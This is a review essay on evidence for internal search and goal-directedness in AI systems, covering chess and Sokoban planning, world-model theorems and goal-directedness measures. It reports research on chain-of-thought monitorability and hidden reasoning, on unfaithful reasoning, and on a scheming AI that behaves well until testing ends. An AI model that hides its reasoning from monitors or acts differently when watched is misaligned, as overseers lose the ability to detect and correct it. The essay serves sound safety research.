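Open research problems are a harder test, because the training data contains no answer as good as the one the search is meant to find. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) gave one language model 25,600 attempts at each of several such problems and compared three ways of using them. The first was independent sampling. The second was OpenEvolve, an evolutionary program that puts earlier attempts into the prompt for later ones. The third was the paper's own method, TTT-Discover, which also reuses earlier attempts but changes the model's weights after every 512 attempts, with an objective that favours the best attempts over a good average.

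| Problem | Best human result | Independent sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Program for an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | no figure | 1,161 |

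Erdős's problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occurs too often. Independent sampling beat both the best human bound and the previous AI record of 0.380924. But its fastest program for the chip took nearly four times as long to run as the best human program. TTT-Discover did best of the three methods on every problem in the table. The comparison with OpenEvolve is less informative, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the length limit cut off many of its answers.

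The best of 25,600 draws from a normal distribution lies about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, and ten times as many draws would add only about half a standard deviation. TTT-Discover gets around these diminishing returns by shifting the whole distribution. Over 50 rounds of training, the model's typical attempts at the chip program improved.

Even the independent sampling relied heavily on directed search. In the mathematical problems, each attempt was a computer program that could run for up to ten minutes, and most of these programs used optimisation algorithms. The model sampled the programs independently, but it had learned how to write them from its training data.

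Random sampling therefore succeeds where earlier training has already made good candidates likely. Finding the best of 25,600 samples from a trained model takes about 15 bits of selection, which luck and a reliable checker can explain. Getting an equally good result from random tokens would be far too unlikely to attribute to luck. The two assessments differ because only the first baseline includes the model's training. The premise that chance can't explain an AI system's abilities therefore holds only for a baseline that leaves out the training.

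### The claim that the space is too large

The size of a search space can also mislead people into thinking that learning is impossible. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning it would take an unrealistic amount of computation. As Gyges summarises their argument, even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, too many for any machine learning system to do better than chance.

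But 10^270 is also roughly the number of strings of 68 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and chatbots routinely write sensible replies longer than that. A model writes 68 words by making 68 successive choices, so it doesn't have to consider every string, and what it has learned from one sentence helps it with many similar ones. Gyges points out that nearly all the possibilities are nonsense that no sensible algorithm would produce. He adds that if the number of possibilities made the task impossible, the autocorrect on a phone couldn't work either.

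Proofs of intractability usually concern the hardest cases in a class of problems. If the class includes every possible pattern of behaviour, the hardest cases may be nothing like human conversation, so a valid proof may not apply to the data that developers use. Working chatbots show that a system can perform far better than chance in a space of this size, though they don't show that AI can learn everything people can do.

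The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which people sometimes read as a similar obstacle, prove roughly that all search algorithms do equally well when you average their results over all possible problems. Suppose there are four closed boxes in a row, each of which may or may not contain a prize, so there are 16 possible arrangements. You open the first box and find a prize, which leaves eight. Each remaining box contains a prize in four of those eight, so opening the box next to your last success is no better than opening the one farthest from it. Even after opening three boxes, you can't predict the fourth any better than by tossing a coin.

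The theorem is correct, but its average gives equal weight to every arrangement, and almost all arrangements have no pattern. With a million boxes, fewer than one arrangement in 10^29 has a description even 100 bits shorter than a complete list of the boxes' contents. The problems that people want to solve come mostly from that minority. In those problems, prizes tend to be near other prizes, so it helps to look next to the last one found. Gyges likewise says that most real problems have something in common, which is why a technique that works on one often works on another.

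The theorems do rule out a method that beats chance on every kind of problem. If a trained network does well on new problems, its structure, its data or its training must already suit them in some way. In Madhow and Wang's result, the match comes from assuming that a small network could explain the data. If the labels came from coin tosses, no small network would fit them, and the bound would no longer guarantee any success on new cases.

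## Whether capable systems search internally

A network that does well on new problems may have learned a pattern that covers them, or it may compare possibilities as it runs. The difference matters for premise 5 of the argument, that the system itself does the steering, and for premise 6, because a system that compares possibilities needs some standard for preferring one of them. Theorists have tried to prove that good enough behaviour requires a particular internal structure, and experimenters have examined the internal workings of individual networks.

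### From behaviour to structure

The *agent structure problem* is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the idea, traces it to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant and to Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), which came with a bounty for progress on it. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair tries to state the problem mathematically.

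Altair uses "agent-like behaviour" to mean roughly what Yudkowsky calls optimisation. Agent-like structure, in his sense, has three parts: a model of the world that improves with observation, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values used to select the preferred result.

Good performance in a simple world doesn't require any of these. If a maze has no loops, you can always get out by keeping a hand on the left wall. The theorem Altair wants would therefore have to cover a wide variety of environments.

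Lookup tables are a harder problem, because for any system that performs well, there could be a table that gives the same response to every sequence of observations. The table would be impossibly long, like the list of instructions that would replace Soares's biologist, so limiting the length of a system's description would exclude it and leave more compact programs. The limit can't be too strict, though, because no ten-line program does well in a complicated world. Altair also suggests adding new environments until one produces observations that the table has no row for.

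Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the minimum degree of agent structure a network must have, based on how many parameters it has, how long it ran and how well it did. This isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined "degree of agent structure" precisely enough for the claim to be true or false. He would find a disproof just as exciting. A limit on description length may also be the wrong condition for real networks, if gradient descent favours efficient use of a fixed amount of computation over short programs.

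### What a competent agent must know

One result on Altair's list was that systems that perform well end up containing a model of their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Here it means a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

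The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal and the history so far. A goal may be a sequence, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences.

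The agent must also be competent. For every goal with up to n steps, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy determines every transition probability P to within

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If the true probability is 30%, the goals have up to 201 steps, and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error is at most about 5 percentage points. An agent that succeeds only 10% as often as the best possible one would have to handle goals of about 1,800 steps for the same guarantee.

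The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose an unreliable coffee machine delivers a cup on 30% of presses. You tell the agent to press the button 100 times and get either at most r cups or more than r cups, and its first action must commit it to one of these goals. Getting more than r cups is much more likely if r is 10, and much less likely if r is 50. As you raise r by one cup at a time, the best possible agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches 30, the first number for which that is the better bet. You can therefore infer the machine's 30% success rate from the agent's choices without watching the machine.

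A poor agent makes mistakes near the switching point, where the two goals are almost equally likely. An agent with half the best possible chance of success could choose wrongly only for r between 28 and 31. Your estimate would still be between 28% and 32%.

The result depends on the agent having goals that take several steps. An agent that just needs the best chance of a cup on the next press has to know only that pressing works better than waiting, so it would behave the same way whether the machine worked 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent with only such immediate goals needn't contain any information about the probabilities.

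They also tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Chance and hidden information

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, provided that its failure rate δ is below one half. Without this condition, it could choose between the two goals offered each time by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

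Cifuentes also shows that simpler choices are enough. You could have the agent choose between two goals, getting one cup on the next press or getting a run of failures. Suppose it always picks the likelier goal. If it picks one cup over four failures in a row, but three failures in a row over one cup, the machine must work between 27.6% and 31.8% of the time. With goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

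The other extension is to agents that can't see which state they are in. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the test goals have no deadline and an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete every visit they require. The only difficult decision is which goal to commit to at the start, and for that the agent needs the odds and some arithmetic. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. It also fails if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state.

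This case shows especially clearly that a world model is not a search. The agent acts optimally by moving at random after its first choice. More generally, someone could work out every choice in advance and store the results in a table. You could recover the coffee machine's odds from the table, even though the agent would do no planning when it used it. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

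A world model isn't a goal either. In the theorem, the goal is an input, so the result applies to the kind of system Christiano described. Planning means calculating a policy from a model and a goal, while *inverse reinforcement learning* means trying to recover a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues recover the model from a policy and a goal, so they have to know the goal beforehand. They also note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a goal only from the best policy in several environments.

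Even so, the theorem rules out more than some older results do. According to Richens and colleagues, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 proves only that a certain kind of controller acts without randomness, though it is often said to prove that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. A controller that always does the same thing would qualify. Coherence arguments have a similar weakness, as Shah's twitching robot shows.

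### What experimenters look for

Researchers who report "planning" inside a network may mean different things by it. A taxi driver who pictures the bridge ahead while following the only route he knows represents a future state but isn't searching. If he compares the bridge with the tunnel, he is searching, though he may do this for any destination and any priority the passenger names. If he picks the route past his favourite café no matter who is in the car, he is choosing by a value that stays the same across tasks. Comparing alternatives is evidence of inner search, but only a stable value would be good evidence that the system has a goal of its own.

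The usual first step is to train a *probe*, a small predictor whose input is the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict a chess network's move two turns ahead, the information is present in some form. But a powerful enough probe could compute the move from the board position encoded in that activity, so experimenters keep their probes simple. The network might also carry the information without using it, so experimenters change the internal activity and check whether the output changes as expected.

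### Look-ahead in chess

The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues reached grandmaster strength with only a one-move comparison outside the network, but that result didn't show what happened inside it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the inside of a different network, the one in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that normally combines a network with a search program. The researchers switched the search off and used puzzles that Leela's network could solve but a weaker one couldn't.

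Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal results for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of that puzzle, then copied the results for one square from the altered run into the original. For most squares this made little difference. But in the middle layers, replacing the results for the square where the network's next move after the current one would land often made it miss the right move in the current position. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network identified a single best line.

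This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. It doesn't show whether the network compares different lines of play, because Jenner and colleagues looked only at single lines. They also used the kind of puzzles where looking ahead should matter most.

Later work extends the finding but complicates it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. It also found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. Playing strength rose through the layers, but the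 network sometimes reached the solution to a puzzle in a middle layer and then switched to a different move by the end, apparently because the final layers favour safer moves. A conventional search program would keep a forced win once it had found one. Leela's network seems to combine some look-ahead with general heuristics that can override it.

### Plans in Sokoban

The clearest case of inner search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve. Good play therefore requires thinking several moves ahead.

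In 2019 researchers at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game or a planning program. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it keeps an internal state and processes it several times before each move. It solved more puzzles when it could run extra rounds of processing before its first move, whereas a lookup table would not benefit from extra time.

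Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For each square of the warehouse, they trained one probe to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square, if at all, and another to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Together, the predictions mapped the route the network was going to follow, and the map became more accurate as the network ran more rounds.

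They then altered the plan in puzzles with a short route and a long one. When they changed the internal activity to represent the long route, the network usually took it, so the plan influenced the network's decisions. Plans of this kind appeared at about the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra rounds. Bush and colleagues thought the process strongly resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

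*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism. In the network it studies, a box's future route appears as a trail of high activity across a grid, with a separate grid for each direction. The weights connecting these grids encode how a push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a world model. Each round, the trail grows by one step from the box or from the target. If it hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so a different route can replace them.

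This comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an optimizer. The network builds a route, rejects it because of a predicted problem and builds another. Nobody programmed this procedure into it, and the reward depended only on how well it played. The search carried out by training can therefore produce a network that itself searches, which was only a theoretical possibility when they wrote in 2019.

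In an earlier study, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their network often walked back and forth at the start of a puzzle, even though each step slightly reduced its reward. It did this less when they gave it extra rounds of processing first, which suggests that the pacing gave it time to plan.

These networks are small, though. The one that paced has about 1.3 million weights, while large language models have billions. Sokoban also suits inner search unusually well, because the layout differs in every puzzle, the rules are simple, and a recurrent network can repeat one small calculation as many times as the puzzle requires. Mazes that change every time were already an exception to the compute argument.

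### Rhymes chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku looks beyond the next token when it writes rhyming couplets. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find that it didn't, since language models produce one token at a time.

Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers broke the model's internal activity into thousands of *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

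The planned word also affected the words before it, so the model was building the line towards an ending it had already represented rather than choosing a rhyme halfway through. In this case, a language model represented a future state and the representation affected what it did.

Two candidate words were active together, which is preliminary evidence that the model represented alternatives. But the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out a line for each word and compared them. It might simply have had a stronger association with "rabbit". Rhymes are also a favourable case for finding planning, since the rhyme scheme almost determines where the planned word must go. Anthropic's researchers say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

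Some apparent foresight may also have a simpler explanation. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, point out that what helps a model predict the next token often helps with later ones too, so a model could carry useful information forward without having computed it for that purpose. They trained models without any incentive to prepare for later tokens, and on ordinary text these models did almost as well as normally trained ones. Preparation seemed to matter more in larger models, though. The interventions on rhymes are harder to explain this way, because the word "rabbit" is of little use for predicting the start of the next line unless the line is going to end with it.

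### Reasoning that isn't written down

The compute argument against inner search is strongest for a single pass, so it matters how much a model can do before it writes anything. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures this on 43 benchmarks from different fields. "CoT" stands for *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers make models answer without it and estimate how long a person takes on tasks that a model gets right half the time. They worry that models that can reason at length without writing it down could hide dangerous plans from anyone who monitors the text.

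OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines what makes models better at reasoning without writing. One cause is lower *perplexity* in the base model, which means that it predicts text better. A perplexity of eight means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to a model's design also improve reasoning without writing. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

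The connection with perplexity plausibly arises because people often write down a conclusion without the reasoning that led to it, so a model that predicts their text well has to fill in some of that reasoning within a pass. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with better perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down, and wants all the leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. The post also mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers much as Geiping and colleagues' model does. If the report is right, the compute argument is weaker for at least one leading model.

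None of this shows that the models search, because a model can reason through several steps without considering alternatives. In the same study as the rhymes, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. The model took two steps without comparing options. A longer chain of steps would let a model complete longer tasks without writing out its reasoning, and so would a better memory or quicker recognition of familiar problems. To find out whether a model had compared several options, researchers would need to study language models the way Bush and colleagues studied Sokoban.

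### Search on the page and around the model

Search in written reasoning is much easier to establish. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One model learned only from correct solutions, and another from full records of search programs' attempts, including dead ends and backtracking. The second model was 25% more accurate. After further training, it solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the search programs could solve.

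Reinforcement learning can encourage such behaviour without any examples of search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded mainly for correct final answers in mathematics and programming. During training, the model reasoned at greater length and more often stopped to question an approach and try another. Its success rate with one attempt at problems from a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The base model had read many texts in which people correct themselves, so training may have strengthened an existing habit rather than created a new one. Either way, the finished model generates and compares candidates when it runs, so language models do carry out inner search in their written reasoning, though not necessarily within a single pass through the network.

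The text may still be an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. A model that compares several options in writing may therefore choose between them for reasons it doesn't mention. This is less of a worry on a problem like Countdown, because the model usually needs the written steps to find the answer.

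The search can also run in software around the model. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it reasoned in a single sequence. It solved 74% when a program asked it for several possible next steps, asked it to judge how promising each one was, and kept the best five. Most of that success came from combining the model's suggestions and judgements with the program's comparisons. Someone who tested the model alone would have badly underestimated the whole system, while seeing only the system's results might lead them to credit the model with a search that the program ran.

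### A value that stays the same

A system that searches still needs a standard for choosing among options. In chess, this standard is easy to identify because Leela's network estimates who will win from every position, and the standard is the same in every game. In Sokoban, the network's plans always move boxes to targets. But each network does only one task, so nobody can tell whether it would apply the same standard in other tasks.

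The most direct attempt to find a goal inside a trained network used a simple maze game. The network controlled a mouse, and during training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identified 11 parts of the network that track the position of the cheese. By changing the activity of these parts, the researchers could often draw the mouse towards a place they chose.

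The network therefore does represent something like a target, which it uses to choose its moves. But it doesn't always pursue the same target, because it heads for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The information about the cheese is also spread over several parts of the network, so changing one part gave only partial control. This differs greatly from Altair's description of an agent, in which values are represented separately.

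The language-model experiments provide even less evidence of a stable value. Claude 3.5 Haiku aimed for "rabbit" because the previous line ended in "grab it", and a different first line would have produced a different target. The programs and prompts in the Countdown and 24 experiments also supplied the number to reach. These targets fit Christiano's view that the goal is in the prompt.

To show otherwise, an experimenter would have to find internal activity that affects a model's choices in unrelated tasks, such as selling furniture and organising a conference, when neither prompt mentions what the activity represents. Changing that activity should shift the choices in both tasks in the same direction, for instance towards whichever option keeps the model running longer.

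## Whether goal-directed behaviour grows with capability

An experiment like that would test for a lasting value inside a single model. Soares instead predicts that as AI systems get better at long tasks, they will behave more and more as though they want things. One of his readers complained in 2023 that nobody had said how to measure this. Several groups have since proposed measures, and the hardest part has been separating goal-directedness from ability.

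### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system makes sense if it helps you predict what the system does. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares two predictions of a system's actions. One assumes that the system is pursuing a particular goal, and the other gives every available action the same probability. The score is how much more accurate the first prediction is than the second.

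Their example is a mouse that starts midway between two places where there might be cheese. It can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. To predict its moves from the goal of getting cheese, you have to allow for mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider a range of imaginary mice, from hopeless to perfect. An imaginary mouse takes each action with a probability proportional to

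exp(β × U),

where U is the expected utility of the action and β sets how reliably the mouse chooses the better one. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and if β is very large, it hardly ever makes a mistake. No other behaviour with the same average utility is more random, so the formula assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it does. The score is then the average, over the real mouse's actions, of

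log π_β(action) − log(1/n),

where π_β(action) is the probability that the best-fitting imaginary mouse takes that action, and n is the number of actions available.

The best-fitting imaginary mouse here also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability in bits is 0.8 log2 0.8 + 0.2 log2 0.2, or about −0.72, compared with −1 for a coin toss. The real mouse scores the difference, 0.28 bits, and one that always found the cheese would score 1 bit. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.) Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 1 bit, since β can be negative and such behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

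The score depends on which outcomes you think the goal might concern. Suppose a green light is an instruction to fetch the cheese, a red light is an instruction to avoid it, and the mouse always obeys. If the two lights are equally common, the mouse gets the cheese half the time, so its score for cheese alone is zero. If the utility can also depend on the light, the score is 1 bit. A language model that takes its goal from the prompt is like this mouse, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction when measuring such systems.

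If you don't know a system's goal, you can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. The class must exclude utilities for the actions themselves, because otherwise any system that acts without randomness, including Shah's twitching robot, gets the maximum score. For the same reason, they don't think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be informative.

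They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and wind sometimes blows the agent one square towards it. In the first experiment, they replaced between 10% and 90% of a good policy's moves with random ones. As expected, the score fell towards zero as the share of random moves increased.

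The second experiment kept the policy optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to a strip along the edge. The score for the true goal fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the strip and so looked as if it cared only about those few squares. An observer would have been right that the agent was pursuing a goal but wrong about which one, like the aliens who watched early humans.

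MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent will score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. An observer can therefore measure the agent without waiting a week, but a high score doesn't show whether the agent values something for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

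Computing the score requires running many policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical outside small worlds. A more basic problem with using the score to test Soares's prediction is that it rises with ability at the task almost by definition. If a mouse's sense of smell improves, it will find the cheese more often and score as more goal-directed, even if it tries no harder than before.

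### Random goals and random policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to name a goal. They consider two ways of producing a policy. You could pick one at random from all possible policies, or you could pick a reward at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π as

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy),

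which is a likelihood ratio.

A world with ten states and four actions in each has 4^10 policies, or about a million, so a random choice has about a one in a million chance of producing any particular policy. If one random reward in 10,000 leads to a certain policy, that policy scores about 100. A policy of staying put in every state would score close to zero, because almost any reward makes some states worth leaving.

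In practice, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess how a policy came about. If it assigns a 90% probability that the policy came from a random reward, and both origins were equally common beforehand, the ratio is 9. In 10,000 small random worlds, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state. High-scoring policies tended to keep moving and pass through states with many exits. Earlier research had linked both tendencies to seeking power, since an agent in such a state has more options.

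They also have a version in which only a few states carry a reward, so a good policy requires looking further ahead. They adapted this to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, by training some copies on feedback about every token of a solution and others on feedback about only one token or ten. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity could tell them apart, even when they had learned from a different set of maths problems. This shows that a classifier can detect how a model was trained, but it is much less clear that it detects goals, because predicting one randomly chosen token takes no more planning than predicting all of them.

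The definition also favours ordinary goals. A policy scores highly if it is nearly optimal for many of the possible rewards. A policy that single-mindedly pursued a very peculiar goal might be nearly optimal for few other rewards, and would then score low. The definition could therefore give low scores to the AI systems that most worry Soares and Yudkowsky, which are those with goals nobody would have guessed.

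### Ability and its use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to take ability out of the measure. They ask how much of its ability a model uses when someone gives it a goal:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (possible − random).

"Actual" is how well the model does, "random" is how well random actions do, and "possible" is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose random actions earn 2 points, and the model could earn 10 but earns 8. Its goal-directedness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. A weaker model that could earn only 5 points, and earns all 5, has a goal-directedness of 1, even though it scores lower.

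The quantity "possible" is difficult to measure, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. A single measurement of an 8 cm block will typically be out by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements will typically be out by 0.2 cm. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulate 10,000 towers built by a model that makes errors of the size found in that test and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

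The other tasks were harder. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which takes some thought. In another, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these with the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. The length of the text the models had to track didn't explain the drop. Telling models to "really go for it" helped, but they still did worse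 than their abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general property of a model. The ranking also broadly matched how readily the models rebuilt a tower that had fallen down, but it had little to do with their capability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only task, yet no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement.

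This counts against a simple version of the prediction, in which any gain in ability makes a model more goal-directed. It counts less against Soares's version, because he would expect a model that is bad at long tasks to lose sight of what the first step was for, and taking one careless measurement looks very much like that. What Everitt and colleagues call a failure to use abilities could also be the lack of another ability, keeping several parts of a task in order. They checked the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, but a model can know the right approach and still be unable to follow it through.

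"Possible" may also be too low, because a model might be careless in the separate tests too. The study left out reasoning models, which tended to invent the results of their own actions. Models of this kind have since done the most to lengthen the tasks AI can complete. The study also measured only goals given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to be brief. A model that rushes a measurement for that reason would be pursuing a different goal, but the formula would score it as less goal-directed.

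### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Failures can be evidence of goals too. A system with the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake, while a confused system should make a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have an average squared error of 100. *Error-incoherence* is the share of that error due to variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

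Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions such as whether the model wants to survive. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer attempts had more variance, even though they were right about as often. This suggests that the pattern isn't just due to harder questions taking longer.

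The results for model size were mixed. Larger models in the Chinese Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and perhaps slightly less. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. Larger networks did better, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

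Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about goals that developers reward by mistake, which would show up as bias.

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. A model could have tiny errors that were nearly all variance and still be extremely good at pursuing whatever it pursued. He also objects that the small networks in the imitation experiment were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. And an AI hiding its intentions would behave well during the tests, so its few errors might look random.

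Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that a scheming AI would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. That is true once the AI acts, but tests won't detect the bias if the AI waits until they are over. He also defended the claim about size, saying that more intelligent systems made less consistent errors in two of three settings. One of those two was the imitation experiment, and the other was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. Only the third setting, where the results were mixed, measured language models.

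RobertM accepted the finding about longer reasoning, but other readers doubted that it shows much about models. One thought harder tasks would obviously produce more slips, and saw no reason for them to produce more consistent misbehaviour. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of argument can make more answers to a question seem plausible than a short chain can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering them.

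The two sides also argued about whether goal-directed systems are rare. The paper points out that systems which optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time. RobertM replied, in text he had Claude write, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and language models do that. The paper's argument repeats the mistake of counting possible minds, this time to reassure readers. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said that developers have to work hard for every such property. But they are already working hard to make models finish long tasks.

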